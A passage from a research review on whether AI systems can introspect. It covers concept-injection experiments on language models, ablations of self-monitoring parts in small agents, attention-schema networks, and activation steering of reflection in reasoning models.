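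Lindsey tested two mundane explanations. The first was that injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. The second was that the model might claim to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the injected concept. He therefore invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

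The ability was narrow, however. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In some failures, the concept plainly influenced the sentence in which the model denied detecting anything, for example by adding a remark about a calm ocean. In successes, the model often added colourful details that nobody can verify. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the models had not been trained on the task and had to introspect in a single pass through the network.

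Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four parts. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must run inside the model, not through text it has already written. The model must also register the state internally before putting it into words. A model with "bread" strongly active may say "bread" when asked what is on its mind without first registering that state, just as it would say "bread" in answer to any open question. Lindsey didn't test this fourth part directly, and most of the later argument is about it.

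### Repeating the experiment in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't access Claude's internal activity, so they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Many of these models also report injections, but they have been less good at identifying what was injected. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it was sensitive to an injection's strength but not to its source. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often tell that something was wrong and then made up a concept to go with it.

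Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, explain why a model's ability to detect an injected concept can differ from its ability to name it. They injected 500 concepts into the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Detection worked best when they injected a concept in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late layers. Naming is also less impressive. If someone adds a bread pattern shortly before the model chooses its next word, it isn't surprising that the model says "bread". To detect an injection, the model has to register that its activity doesn't fit the context.

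The wording of the prompt strongly affects test results. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it was reading an earlier part of the conversation, so any detection had to rely on what the model had stored. With a plain prompt, the model reported an injection in 0.3% of cases. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even with the plain prompt, the model's middle layers carried a clear signal towards "yes", but it faded in the last layers before reaching the output.

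The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the model understanding the information in the prompt. A related post, *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, reports similar shifts from prompts that described the mechanism incorrectly, were vague, or used poetic language about echoes and resonance. Perhaps such prompts make the model more likely to treat an inner life as possible, and that is enough to bring out a signal that training had suppressed.

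#### Doubts about the word "yes"

Lindsey's control for a general bias towards "yes" has failed in some models. Godet found that injection moved Mistral-22B towards "yes" by a similar amount on the introspection question and on absurd ones, such as whether the model believes that 1 + 1 = 3. *Introspection or entropy?* made a similar comparison in other open models and concluded that none met its conditions for introspection. If injection simply scrambles an answer that would otherwise be a confident "no", some of the scrambled answers will be "yes" and will look like detections.

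Godet later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance when the task had no yes-or-no answer. A reply to sceptics in the discussion of *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test, in which researchers inject a concept while the model reads one of five sentences, then ask it which one. Larger models were more accurate. A bias towards "yes" can't produce these results, so it probably explains some of the apparent detections in some models, but not the whole effect.

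### The two conditions

Singh and colleagues accept that models respond to injections but deny that this establishes introspection. They think a test can establish introspection only if it meets two conditions. First, it must require privileged access, so that the model can't solve it using only clues in the text. Second, it must require second-order computation, in which the model represents one of its own representations rather than merely acting on it. Either process can produce the same report, so a test meets the second condition only if the two processes would give different results. Singh and colleagues examined two existing experiments and concluded that neither meets both conditions.

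In one of them, a model sees examples in its prompt and learns to predict labels that researchers have derived from its own hidden activity as it handles conflicting information. A simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well using only the model's initial encodings of the names involved, before the model had processed any context, so what looks like self-monitoring may be something simpler. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picked up on something as basic as how common each name is. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model could no longer predict the labels. The experiment therefore does not show privileged access.

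The other was concept injection. It meets the privileged-access condition because the text contains no trace of the injected pattern. To test the second condition, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing. Instead, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They reasoned that if the model monitors its internal states, it might be able to distinguish this odd prompt from tampering with those states.

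The models mostly couldn't tell an injected thought from a strange prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections. But when they could choose only between an injected thought and nothing unusual, they also reported injections in the trials with the strange prompt. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues infer that models could have succeeded in the original experiment through a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They add that if Lindsey's test did measure introspection, this Llama model would be substantially more introspective than the Claude model he tested, which is hard to believe of a 2024 model.

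The result is stronger evidence against the test than against introspection. A person can notice a sudden low mood without knowing whether bad news or a fever caused it, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't feel their own mood. Singh and colleagues allow in a footnote that a system could genuinely monitor its states without detecting where they come from. They also expect that researchers could train models to distinguish the two kinds of interference. They have shown that we can't tell from a high detection rate which of two quite different capacities a model has.

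### The case that something real is going on

The best reply comes from studying how models detect injections. Macar and colleagues searched Gemma 3 for features, recurring patterns of activity that each respond to something specific, and found two groups involved in detection. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" and are most active when nobody has interfered with the model. "Evidence carriers" become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and different concepts activate different ones, but they act on a common set of gates.

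Macar and colleagues then intervened on the gates. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their undisturbed level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' disturbed activity into a run without an injection produced a false detection rate of up to 25.1%. Features that promote "Yes" had no such effect, which counts against the theory that injections work by pushing the model towards agreement. Another test subtracted one concept's pattern from another's and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered a detection. If a single direction meant "yes", its reverse should have meant "no".

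Even so, general sensitivity to irregularity would also take the form of a circuit that outputs "No" unless something upstream is odd. A next experiment could give a model one of Singh's strange prompts and check whether the prompt turns down the same gates. If it does, the circuit detects oddity of any kind. If only tampering turns them down, the case for introspection becomes much stronger.

Evidence that models can identify an injected concept has a different weakness. Kulveit and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and measured how much information the model's choice among the nine gave about which one had been injected. The more informative prompt raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where guessing would give 0 and perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17. They think this rules out generic noise, and it does show that the model's choice depends on the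 particular concept. But reading out an injected concept is the first-order ability that Macar and colleagues consider unsurprising. Detecting an injection may therefore require only a general signal that something is unusual, and a model could both detect and identify the concept without representing its own thoughts as thoughts.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday use. He inserted an out-of-place word, again "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own if he also injected the bread pattern into its activity from before the reply. The text was the same both times, so the model evidently consulted its earlier activity as well. A simpler explanation is possible here too, since a model with bread already active may just find that the word fits.

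Shiller's December 2026 review attributes much of models' apparent introspection to other factors. He concedes that definite conclusions aren't yet possible, because the models most likely to really introspect belong to the leading companies and outsiders can't inspect them. But since open models produce similar results for less interesting reasons, he argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. Shiller has also examined how models' trained self-image leads them to deny having mental states.

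There is good evidence that some models have an internal signal that their activity has been disturbed, and that they can sometimes report it. The evidence on whether they represent their own states in any richer sense is weak.

### Models that know more than they report

Low scores are as hard to interpret as high ones, because a test may fail to draw out a capacity the model has, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. The change from 0.3% to 39.9% with a better prompt is one example, and Macar and colleagues found others by altering the model itself. The table gives their results for three versions of Gemma 3.

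| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The second column shows that before assistant training, the model was saying yes at random, so the drop in the first column doesn't mean that training destroyed most of its introspection. Training made the model much less likely to say yes, and the few detections that remained were real. Macar and colleagues suspect that learning to refuse also teaches a model to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in the model's activity that produces refusals, detections rose far more than false positives did, so a greater readiness to say yes can't explain most of the improvement.

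In another model, OLMo, they found that the ability was absent after the model had learned to imitate good answers, but appeared after it had learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on ordinary preference data from any one domain was enough to produce some ability, although none of the data was designed to teach introspection.

Macar and colleagues got the largest effect from a very small adjustment, a single list of numbers (a bias vector) added to the model's activity at one layer whatever the input. They trained the vector on 400 concepts, rewarding the model for reporting an injected word when there was one and for denying it when there wasn't, and tested it on 100 other concepts. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose by about 55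 points.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the adjustment mainly made the model more assertive in reporting what it could already detect. The adjustment is a fixed list of numbers, so it can't store the answers for new concepts, and it contains far less information than the model does. It also helped when researchers injected a concept at a later layer than the one they had adjusted, and the layers that worked best stayed much the same. Rivera and Africa, who trained more of a model's parameters, reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification on new concepts, also without false positives. Because they changed more of the model, their results are weaker evidence of what it could do before training.

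### Consequences for finding a minimum

This makes it hard to derive a threshold from test scores. Suppose a study found that agents need a detection rate of 20% to do well at some job. Kulveit's Qwen model would score far below that minimum with one prompt and far above it with another, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The minimum would therefore be meaningful only if reported with the prompt, the number of false positives and the effort spent eliciting the ability.

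Errors in the test can also hide a real threshold. Suppose that only models with a true self-awareness score of at least 50 can do a certain job, and that the test reads 10 points too high for half of the models and 10 too low for the rest. No model that the test scores below 40 will manage the job, and every model it scores above 60 will. If the true scores are evenly spread, about half of those it scores between 40 and 60 will manage it too. A researcher who saw these results would probably conclude that self-awareness helps gradually, even though the real threshold is sharp.

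Test scores can also suggest a gain in self-awareness that didn't happen. If a company stops training its models to deny having inner states, scores may jump from one generation to the next even if the models' self-knowledge hasn't changed. If the new generation is also more capable, as new generations usually are, the jump will look like a threshold at which self-awareness improves capability.

An agent also never encounters anything like an injected thought about bread in its work. It could fail to detect every injection and still know which of its answers to check. For most tasks where self-knowledge seems to help, we would want to know the minimum level of this second ability.

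## What happens when a self-monitoring part is removed

An agent might be able to identify which of its answers to check but not use that information. The most direct way to test whether it relies on self-monitoring is to remove, or ablate, the part that does it. This gives a clear result only when that part is separate from the rest of the agent, so most of the evidence comes from small networks built for the purpose.

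### How ablation measures an effect

If Yᵢ(on) is agent i's score with a given part working and Yᵢ(off) is its score without it, the average causal effect over n agents is

(1/n) × Σ ( Yᵢ(on) − Yᵢ(off) )

Suppose three agents score 90, 80 and 85 with the self-monitoring part and 88, 80 and 78 without it. The differences are 2, 0 and 7, so the part's average causal effect is 3 points. Researchers can get both scores for every agent because a trained network can take the same test twice, once with the part and once without it. Doctors have to compare groups of patients because they can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment. Researchers still need several agents, because networks trained from different random settings, known as seeds, can end up working differently.

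A drop in the score doesn't prove that the system was relying on information about itself. Setting a part's output to zero can itself cause damage, since the rest of the network may never have received zeros there. Researchers therefore also try replacing the output with random noise or with values shuffled from other moments, so that the rest of the network still receives a signal, but one unrelated to the present situation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that gives a selected 0.1% of a model's neurons the values they would have had on a different version of the input, which keeps the model's activity within its natural range.

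Removing a self-monitoring part might reduce performance only because removing any part of that size would. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how a small language model handles ambiguous words, controls for this. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on other words in the text. The researchers silenced the heads that seemed to resolve the ambiguity and, for comparison, other heads in the same layer. A similar test of a self-model would also remove, for comparison, a part of similar size and position that carries no information about the system.

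It also matters whether other parts are removed at the same time. In *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a system for modelling mental states, one performance score fell from 95.0% to 62.0% when the researchers removed both the mechanism that updated the system's picture of external objects and the one that updated its picture of the self. The loss of the object mechanism could explain the entire drop.

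Removing a part may change nothing because the part does nothing useful or because other parts cover for it. *AI Mental Models* (2026) reports on a small network with five internal states for deliberation. Removing one state left the correlation between the network's output and the target values at 0.85, while removing another cut it to 0.26. Either explanation could apply to the first state. Testing parts one at a time can't reveal a backup, because the system fails only when both the part and its backup are gone.

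The rest of the network may also have learned to ignore the self-monitoring part. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) examined agents with add-on modules for monitoring themselves. In one agent, the confidence module's output settled at about 0.47 and barely changed over 10,000 steps. Changing that output by 0.5 barely affected which actions the agent chose. The agent already had all the information it needed, so it had no need to learn to use the module. Removing the module would show only that this agent didn't use it.

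### A self-model that the agent's actions bypass

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, by Yin Jun Phua, contains the most thorough ablation of a self-model. Its agents move around a small grid world, with parts modelled on theories of consciousness, though Phua stresses that the agents aren't conscious. In the first experiment, an agent glimpses one of two cues through visual noise and walks to one of two zones to give its answer. On half of the trials it also states its confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. If its confidence is lower, the agent makes no bet and scores no points.

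Each agent keeps the cue in a shared memory called the workspace. Its self-model receives a summary of the workspace, the contents of the network's other memory, the agent's tentative action and two measures of uncertainty. The self-model compresses these inputs, 89 numbers in all, into a signal that varies in only about two independent ways. The agents learned to act by imitating a program that always chose the right move. They learned to predict whether their own answers would be right through a separate training goal.

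Over 20 seeds, the agents answered 88.5% of trials correctly with the self-model on and 88.2% with it off. Turning it off lowered their Type-2 AUROC from 0.92 to 0.50, so their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Without the self-model, the agents gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, to every answer.

In control tests, Phua replaced the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values, which also brought the AUROC down to about 0.50. The agents therefore needed the information in the signal, not just an active connection. The self-model also predicted correctness somewhat better than a standard statistical method of compressing the same data. When Phua left the self-model on but switched off the workspace, it had nothing to monitor. The AUROC was 0.49, and the self-model produced uninformative confidence rather than false certainty.

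The agent's design made the main result almost inevitable. The part that chooses actions reads the workspace directly and receives nothing from the self-model, while the confidence output reads only the self-model. Switching off the self-model therefore couldn't damage the answers, and it was bound to make the confidence useless. Phua chose this design to separate doing a task from knowing how well one has done it. The experiment shows that a system can perform well even when its confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. It can't show that self-monitoring is useless for performance, because these agents had no way to use it when choosing an answer.

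The agents could use the self-monitoring part only when betting. An agent that is right 88.2% of the time and always bets wins an average of 0.76 points per bet offered. If it knew exactly when it was wrong and declined those bets, it would average 0.88. Perfect self-knowledge therefore adds at most 0.12 points per bet at this level of accuracy. For an agent that was right only 60% of the time, perfect self-knowledge would raise the average from 0.20 to 0.60.

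### Cutting the workspace

Phua's second experiment produced a much larger loss, but in agents that had no self-model. Each agent saw two cues, a colour and a type of object, and had to remember both while crossing an empty room before reporting them one after the other. Phua varied how many slots the workspace had. The table shows task success and how well a simple decoder could read a cue from the agent's internal activity during the delay. A decoder score of 0 means no better than with shuffled labels.

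| Workspace slots | Episodes with both reports right | Cue information in internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | About 0.51 |
| 2 | 28.1% | About 0.51 |
| 0 | 0% | About −0.12 |

Task success fell sharply when the workspace lost half its slots, but the decoder did equally well with one to four slots and failed only with none. The success rates come from 20 seeds and the decoder results from five. Another of Phua's tests helps explain the difference. A cue entered a two-slot workspace as strongly as a four-slot one, but distracting images had overwritten it by the second distraction, whereas with four slots it lasted through four distractions. A decoder can succeed if the cue is present during the delay, while the agent needs both cues to last until it reports them. Removing slots can therefore look gradual in its effect on one measure and all-or-nothing on another, and a sweep with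 so few steps can't locate a precise threshold on either.

The four-slot agents made the right choice at only 89.2% of reporting steps, yet got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they count different steps.

This result, too, depends on how the agents were wired. The cues could reach an agent's decisions only through the workspace, so agents without one did little better than guess. The workspace held facts about the world, such as the colour of an object, rather than a model of the agent itself. Removing it showed that an agent needs memory for a memory task, so the drop from 99.5% to 0% is not evidence that performance depends on self-awareness.

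### Robustness that outlasts the self-model

In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace and measured how much noise it took to lower the agents' accuracy at the reporting steps to 75%. Agents with a workspace but no self-model reached that point when the noise was about 4% as large as the signal. Training them with noise, or with standard methods for making networks more robust, didn't help. Agents with a self-model still scored above 80% when the noise was half as large as the signal, the highest level Phua tried.

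The agents remained robust to noise when Phua switched the self-model off and let their actions depend on the workspace alone, so the self-model does not seem to work by filtering out noise. Phua therefore attributes the robustness to the training and design of these agents as a whole. Passing information through a narrow channel isn't a sufficient explanation either, since replacing the self-model with an ordinary compressor gave no protection in a small follow-up with five seeds. The robustness also varied in the follow-up, where two of the five self-model agents fell to 75% accuracy when the noise was about 17% as large as the signal.

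The self-model may have had its effect during training, since agents that had trained with one stayed robust after losing it, while agents that never had one were fragile. Learning to predict their own mistakes might have led the agents to store the cues in a form that was harder to disrupt. However, the two kinds of agent differed in both design and training goals, so the comparison can't show that self-modelling in particular was responsible.

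### Needed for running or needed for learning

Removing a part from a trained system tests whether the system relies on it, while training a new system without the part tests whether it can learn the task another way. A driver who has always used satellite navigation may get lost when it fails, although other drivers learn the same roads without it. Together, the two experiments have four possible results.

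| Removing the part after training | Training without the part | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Little loss | The system relies on the part, but there is another way to do the task |
| Large loss | Large loss | The part is needed for both learning and running, at least with this design and amount of training |
| Little loss | Large loss | The part helps the system learn and is then dispensable |
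| Little loss | Little loss | The task doesn't need the part |

An experiment can support the claim that a capacity is required only if a system trained without the part performs worse. Even then, a larger network or longer training might make up the difference.

### Agents that model their own attention

Researchers have run both experiments on artificial agents with an attention schema. Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues, holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested this with a simple video game. A ball falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise covers most of the grid, but the agent can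 move a clear window of 3 by 3 pixels, which serves as its attention. A second grid, the attention schema, shows where the window is.

The agent could earn up to 5 points per game for keeping the ball inside the window. With the schema, it learned to score about 3.5. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema after training, its performance fell greatly. Agents that trained without the schema from the start reached only about 0.4, even after 150,000 games. Missing information alone doesn't explain their failure, because the window is visible in the main grid as a clean patch surrounded by noise. Wilterson and Graziano concede that more training or a more powerful network might have made up for the missing schema.

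These agents received their self-model as an extra input that was always accurate. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop one itself, and when it would need one. They replaced the display with a black square that started in the same place as the agent's window but that the agent could move separately. When half of the background pixels were noise, the agents scored as follows, with negative scores meaning more failures than successes.

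| Condition | Tracking the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Square moves as the agent learned | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. From the square alone, a separate network could identify the window's exact position 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% by guessing. The picture alone revealed the position 60% of the time, and the picture and square together revealed it 81% of the time. An agent with a perfect built-in copy of the window scored no better than this agent, whose square held only partial information about it.

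The choice of control also affects the result. Removing the square lowered the tracking score by 4.56 points, while moving it at random lowered the score by 2.81. Piefke and colleagues consider random movement the fairer test, because the agent had never trained with an empty display. That unfamiliarity probably explains some of the extra loss from removal, but lost information may also contribute, since even a randomly moving square starts in the right place and moves down at the same rate as the window.

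The agents needed a schema most at intermediate noise, when about half of the background pixels were black. Moving the square at random did little harm at either extreme, because the ball was easy to see with no noise and the clear window stood out when every background pixel was black. Yet even with an all-black background, the square's learned movements carried information about the window. A researcher who found this information inside the agent might have concluded that the agent needed it, and only an intervention could show otherwise.

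Piefke and colleagues had also removed the original agent's memory, and they suggest that memory or a larger network could make the schema less useful. If so, the need for this self-model would depend on how well the agent could get the same information elsewhere.

#### Whether added complexity explains the gain

An attention schema usually adds layers to a network, and those layers might improve its performance whatever they represent. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to an internal controller. Apart from a baseline with no controller, the designs used the same kinds of components. The agents worked in teams to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The design in which the controller predicted and regulated attention did best, although Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage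 marginal.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, addressed complexity more directly. They reasoned that any general benefit from extra layers should appear in tasks unrelated to attention. Networks with and without a schema did about equally well at classifying pictures, and at learning to classify new kinds of picture after initial training. These comparisons give no sign of a general benefit, though they could have missed a small difference.

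The schema did help when networks had to interpret one another. One network, the receiver, had to distinguish real records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. It was right 81% of the time when both networks had a schema and 53% when neither did, where chance was 50%. Most of the benefit came from giving the observed network a schema. Accuracy was 71% when only that network had one and 55% when only the receiver did.

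In another test, two networks coloured in a picture together, earning more for covering new pixels and less for overlapping. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs in which neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner held back. Farrell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a network with a schema is easier to predict.

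The benefit may come from sparser attention rather than from self-modelling. In this design, the schema network also switches off some of its own attention, which makes the pattern sparser, and the ordinary network has no such mechanism. Sparse patterns might be easier to tell from scrambled ones whether or not a network can predict them. A better comparison would keep the extra layers and the switching-off mechanism but train the network to predict something unrelated to itself.

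### Networks that predict their own activity

The idea that self-modelling makes a network more predictable comes from Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and gave some of them the extra job of predicting the activity of their own hidden layers. Training minimised the weighted sum

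L = w_c × L_c + w_s × L_s

where L_c is the classification error, L_s is the self-prediction error, and the weights w_c and w_s set how much each counts. A network can reduce L_s by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict, because training can change both the prediction and the activity it refers to. The networks did become simpler, on two different measures of complexity. The researchers had cut off the self-predicting outputs before measuring, so the change was in the rest of the network and didn't depend on the self-model still being there.

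Becoming simpler didn't generally make the networks more accurate.

| Task | Effect of self-modelling on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Almost none in most networks; a breakdown in the smallest ones when self-prediction counted heavily |
| Small photographs | No improvement |
| Film reviews | A slight improvement, larger when self-prediction counted more |

The breakdown occurred in networks with 64 or 128 hidden units, when self-prediction had 20 or 50 times its basic weight. The greater emphasis on self-modelling made these networks less capable, apparently by using up capacity they needed to recognise digits. In the extreme, a network could predict itself perfectly by keeping its activity constant, but it then couldn't tell one digit from another. Premakumar and colleagues didn't compare self-prediction with other ways of simplifying a network, so even the small gain on film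 reviews may have little to do with self-knowledge.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) had a network disable some of its own components, record what happened, and learn to predict the effects of changes it had not yet tried. Increasing the number of experiments on pairs of components from 4 to 56 more than halved the prediction error. When Tomaszewski shuffled the records as a control, so that they no longer matched each change to its real effect, the error was more than five times as large. The network's predictions therefore depended on real information about how it worked.

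Tomaszewski then tested whether this knowledge helped the network choose how to reorganise itself. The network had the same trained self-model in both conditions, but in one it used the self-model to choose and in the other it chose at random. Using the self-model cut the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.38 to 0.26. But a simpler method that used the recorded results directly, without a learned self-model, did about as well. In a larger image-recognition network, learned predictions helped choose repairs, but no more than spending the same effort on testing repairs directly.

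### Robots that model their own bodies

The four-legged robot from 2006 that recovered from damage shows how a self-model can reduce physical trial and error. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of its shape that would explain the readings. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would rule out the most candidates. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to develop a gait in simulation before trying it physically. When part of one leg came off, it revised the model and found a new gait.

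The engineers compared this method with versions that made the same number of movements but chose them at random. After the damage, the robot's estimate of the broken leg's length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for the random versions. This shows that the robot learned more about itself by choosing informative movements. Every version built a self-model, so the comparison didn't test the effect of removing it, and the engineers didn't report how well the damaged robot would have walked without a self-model.

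Robots can also recover from damage without a self-model, by trying different ways of moving until one works. This requires hundreds or thousands of physical trials, which take time and energy and risk further damage. A robot that can run only a few trials may therefore need its self-model to recover from damage that another robot could overcome by trial and error.

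## What happens when self-knowledge or reflection is edited inside a language model

A language model has no separate self-model to switch off, so researchers edit either its internal activity while it runs or the text it learns from. Most of the experiments in this section target reflection, in which a model re-examines what it has written. Others target its ability to recognise which people, films and places it knows about.

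### Adding a direction

To find a steering direction, researchers collect moments when a model shows some behaviour and similar moments when it doesn't. They average the model's activity over each set and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, which average (3, 1) before the model reflects and (1, 2) before other steps. The reflection direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to a state of (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the average reflective state. In general,

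z′ = z + λd

where z is the model's activity at some layer, d is the direction and λ is the strength of the edit. A positive λ promotes reflection and a negative one suppresses it.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They split the reasoning into paragraphs and labelled a paragraph as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They measured the model's activity at the first token (word or word fragment) of each paragraph, because that is where the model either starts checking or carries on, and they edited the activity only there. Editing every token badly reduced accuracy, even at modest strengths, because each altered state affects the ones after it.

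Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, used a different formula:

h′ = h + αv⟨h, v⟩

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the current activity h points along the reflection direction v. This edit therefore strengthens or weakens the part of h that already lies along v, whereas the first formula adds the same amount every time. If v has length 1, setting α to −1 removes that part completely.

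### Swapping a state between two runs

Researchers can also copy in a state from another run of the model instead of adding a direction. They run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy the state at one point in the first run into the same point in the second, and let the second run finish. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied state carries at least part of the difference. In statistical terms, it mediates the effect of the prompt on the answer.

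Suppose the model's preference for one answer over another is 4 in the first run and −1 in the second, a difference of 5 points. If the swap raises the second score to 2.5, it recovers 3.5 of those points, so the swapped part carries 70% of the difference.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the concept of Texas in the model's activity with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so it was evidently working out the state first and using it to find the capital.

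A test of self-knowledge would need two runs that differ in little besides what the model knows about itself. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, swapped internal states between prompts about things a model knew and things it didn't. This helped them trace how the model retrieves facts, but a state copied from a prompt about a familiar song contains facts about the song as well as any signal that the model recognises it. They had to edit the recognition signal separately to find out what it does.

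A one-way swap also can show only that a state can carry the effect, not that the model relies on that state. Macar and colleagues tested both in their experiments on "gate" features.

### Making models reflect more

Zhu and colleagues used steering to strengthen reflection in five small models. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models had no special training in long written reasoning, while the two DeepSeek-R1 models had learned from the reasoning of a much larger model. They tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

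| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.5 → 36.9 | 0.2 → 6.1 | 5.7 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.8 → 56.8 | 3.9 → 16.1 | 16.2 → 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.0 → 57.7 | 3.5 → 16.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 84.1 → 87.4 | 29.2 → 33.5 | 14.0 → 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 92.7 → 93.5 | 55.8 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 34.6 |

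The steered models also wrote longer answers, often twice as long, but length alone doesn't explain the gains. Zhu and colleagues also forced the models to continue by adding the word "wait" whenever they stopped early. On MATH-500, this made Llama's answers longer than steering did, yet its score fell from 44.0 to 40.1.

Steering may still have helped for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but several models scored well below that without steering. Many of their answers were probably incomplete or in the wrong format, and steering may just have helped them finish more answers.

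Weakening reflection in the two DeepSeek-R1 models had the opposite effect. The larger model's score fell from 92.7% to 91.2% on MATH-500, where its output was 32% shorter, and from 55.8% to 52.9% on AIME.

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, also found that steering raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They gave two small models maths problems with flawed solutions and added a single word or symbol to the end. Gemma3-4B's average accuracy was 59% with "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", 34% with a neutral symbol, and 15% with a word such as "Answer". The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 40%, 30% and 5%.

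Chang and colleagues then steered the models along the directions between these conditions, at one layer and one token. Suppressing reflection changed accuracy more than strengthening it did, and strengthening it worked less well than writing "Wait". They suggest that suppression has the larger effect because a model pushed towards "Answer" only has to stop and repeat the flawed conclusion. It loses the chance to do any more work, including checking. The errors also came from someone else's solution, so the experiment tests whether a model can check a text, and only indirectly whether it monitors itself.

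### Making models reflect less

Yan and colleagues asked how much reflection a model could lose before its accuracy fell. Their tests included GSM8k (school maths word problems), MATH-500 and a multiple-choice exam in high-school computer science. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest suppression of reflection.

| Model | GSM8k | MATH-500 | Computer science | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
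| DeepSeek-R1 Llama, 8 billion | 90.1 → 88.3 | 86.0 → 82.1 | 87.3 → 79.6 | 26–49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen, 14 billion | 95.2 → 95.1 | 91.4 → 89.2 | 95.0 → 95.2 | 24–43% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 96.5 → 96.4 | 93.1 → 92.7 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 11–32% |

The edit cut reasoning tokens by up to 43.2% while preserving accuracy, but this headline figure comes from the 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8k. On MATH-500, the same edit to the same model increased the number of wrong answers by about a quarter.

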